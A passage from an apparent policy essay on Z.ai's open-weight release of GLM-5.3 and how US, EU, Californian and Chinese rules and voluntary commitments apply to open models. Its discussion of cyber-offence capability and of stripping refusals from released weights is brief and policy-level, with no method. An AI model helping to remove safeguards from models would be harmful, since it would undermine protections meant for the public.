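The chance to change course is potentially the most valuable part of delaying a release, because it disappears once the weights are public. Z.ai doesn't appear to have used its delay that way. It announced the approximate release date before the assessments were finished, and it doesn't seem to have said what result would make it cancel. Outsiders would learn much more about how seriously a developer takes the tests if it stated, even loosely, what result would stop the release.

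### Brockman's warning and the reply

On 17 August, three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *The Defender's Window*, a warning to security teams. He wrote that several companies had released open models that were only a few months behind the best models at hacking, and that the next one, due at the end of August, seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name that model, but he linked to GLM-5.3.

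Most of Brockman's post is advice. He thinks AI may eventually favour defenders, but only if companies start now, because models can find and repair old flaws that people had no time to fix. He had asked ChatGPT to check his simple website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. OpenAI sells the tools he recommends, and a warning about a free competitor also suits its business. But he says that competing products would also work, and he concedes that OpenAI had underestimated its own models.

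Clem Delangue of Hugging Face replied three days later. Delangue (2026) agreed that defenders need far more help, but said it should come through open models as well as paid services. He saw the real danger as "asymmetry of power, capabilities and ressources between attackers and defenders". Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-hosting company Vercel, said his engineers had tried GLM-5.3 for finding bugs and that he expected its low cost to help defensive work.

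Brockman and Delangue disagree less than the headlines suggested, since both want defenders to use AI quickly. But Delangue's reply doesn't address timing. Giving everyone access on the same day favours whoever can act first, and an attacker needs only one unpatched machine, while a hospital has to patch all of them. His argument would be stronger if developers gave defenders the model well before everyone else, as Z.ai tried to do on a small scale.

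DeepLearning.AI instead replied that the alarm might exceed the threat, citing Kimi K3's weak record at building exploits. That was a fair point in August, but K3's record did not predict how capable GLM-5.3 would be, and GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's later comparison. Brockman was right about the capability, but it is still unclear whether the threat has accelerated in practice.

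### The American review and the models outside it

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary US government review of up to 30 days for frontier models before their release. GLM-5.3 would not have gone through this review. An earlier draft of the order had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The final order explicitly creates no licensing or permit requirement.

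The White House showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people who had been briefed, reports that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. It also says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. During a review, the company must keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it.

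Tech Brew suggests that one reason for leaving open models out of safety reviews is that anyone can remove their safeguards, which would make a review "pretty toothless". That is true if the review checks only whether the official version refuses. If reviewers removed the refusals first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, officials would learn what the model could do without them, even if they could only advise the company to delay the release.

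The exclusion may not last, since officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models (Mitchell, 2026, in *SCOOP*). Fortune (2026) found that even companies working with open weights weren't sure whether they could submit a model.

Chinese developers would probably not take part in any case. The consultant Joseph Hoefer says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." Officials have considered other measures, such as making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches, or putting the developers on a trade blacklist. These measures would mainly pressure businesses that use the models.

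In June the government placed export controls on Anthropic's closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had improved their security (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The same order against an open model a week after its release would have achieved very little.

### The people who sign nothing

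The commitments and the American review both deal with companies that train models. More than a thousand people have published altered versions on Hugging Face, and nobody has asked them to sign similar commitments. Many use pseudonyms and have published only one model, so it would be hard to know whom to ask.

The hosting site Civitai was among the first signatories of the Thorn principles, in April 2024. It kept hosting models of real people for another year, until payment companies objected. Those models did not necessarily break the principles, which concern children, but the episode suggests that pressure from business partners changed the site's conduct more than its voluntary promises had.

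Z.ai has tried to use its licence to restrict some companies that sell access to GLM-5.3. According to noze, the licence is almost identical to the permissive MIT licence, but adds a condition that a company must pass a Z.ai security review before selling access if it and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over twelve months. That covers the largest cloud companies, which are probably the hosts most likely to filter and keep logs already. Small hosts can sell uncensored access without a review, and Flash has no such condition.

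### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data. The Commission reads "open-source" strictly, so a model doesn't qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires large users to get separate permission. That excludes FLUX.2 [dev], and probably GLM-5.3 because of its $10 billion clause. Flash should qualify.

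The exemption also does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, including with hostile prompts, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties apply to both open and closed models, so they come closer than any American rule to covering the risks of a frontier open release.

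However, some very capable open models may fall below the line. A common rule of thumb puts the calculations at

6 × active weights × training tokens

GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its weights for each token. Training a model that size reaches 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, after about 42 trillion tokens. Z.ai reported training GLM-5, the first model in the series, on 28.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If GLM-5.3 builds on the same training run, it could be below the threshold unless post-training made up the difference. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but it would have had to act quickly because the weights were public two weeks after the announcement.

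Most people who modify models are also exempt from a developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, they take on those duties only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training computation. For a model at the threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Removing a small model's refusals can take ten minutes on a fast graphics processor, or roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ calculations, about five million times fewer. The rule makes sense for a hospital that adapts a model to its paperwork, but it also exempts nearly everyone who makes uncensored models.

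The EU also published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025, which gives companies an agreed way to show that they comply with the Act. Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's first published list of signatories did not include Stability AI, Black Forest Labs, NVIDIA or any Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

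### American federal and state law

The United States has no comparable federal law. Congress could require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, or make them liable for harm their models cause.

Approval before release would matter more for open models than for closed ones, since officials can order changes to a closed model later. Liability is harder to apply. If somebody removes a model's refusals and the altered copy then breaks into a bank unprompted, a court would have to decide whether the original developer was at fault. A developer that expected to lose such cases might stop publishing weights, even for models that do little harm.

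California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law applies to models, including open-weight ones, trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue.

### Chinese promises and official guidance

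In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, also signed domestic safety commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to test models before release, set up safety teams and be more open about their safety work. Z.ai's delay is consistent with the promise to test, but the company has said nothing about the results, despite the promise to be more open.

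China's binding rules mainly cover services. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to pass a security assessment and register the chatbot. The rules apply less to weights that a company publishes for people abroad, which is a large omission. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper write in The Wire China that Chinese companies account for 41% of the models people download from Hugging Face, a site that China blocks.

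Loke and Casper report that in 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly. A think tank linked to the government also tested 15 leading Chinese open models for coding, looking at misuse among other risks. Developers can probably ignore the agency's guidance more safely than the rules on political content.

Loke and Casper think open weights could be a good subject for cooperation between China and the United States. Each government can download the other country's models and test them without relying on anyone else's report. They suggest starting with a working group of technical and policy experts, which might later agree on standards for high-risk open models. Both governments would have to resist using the test results against each other in their trade dispute, and American officials were already considering sanctions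 on Chinese developers when Z.ai released GLM-5.3.
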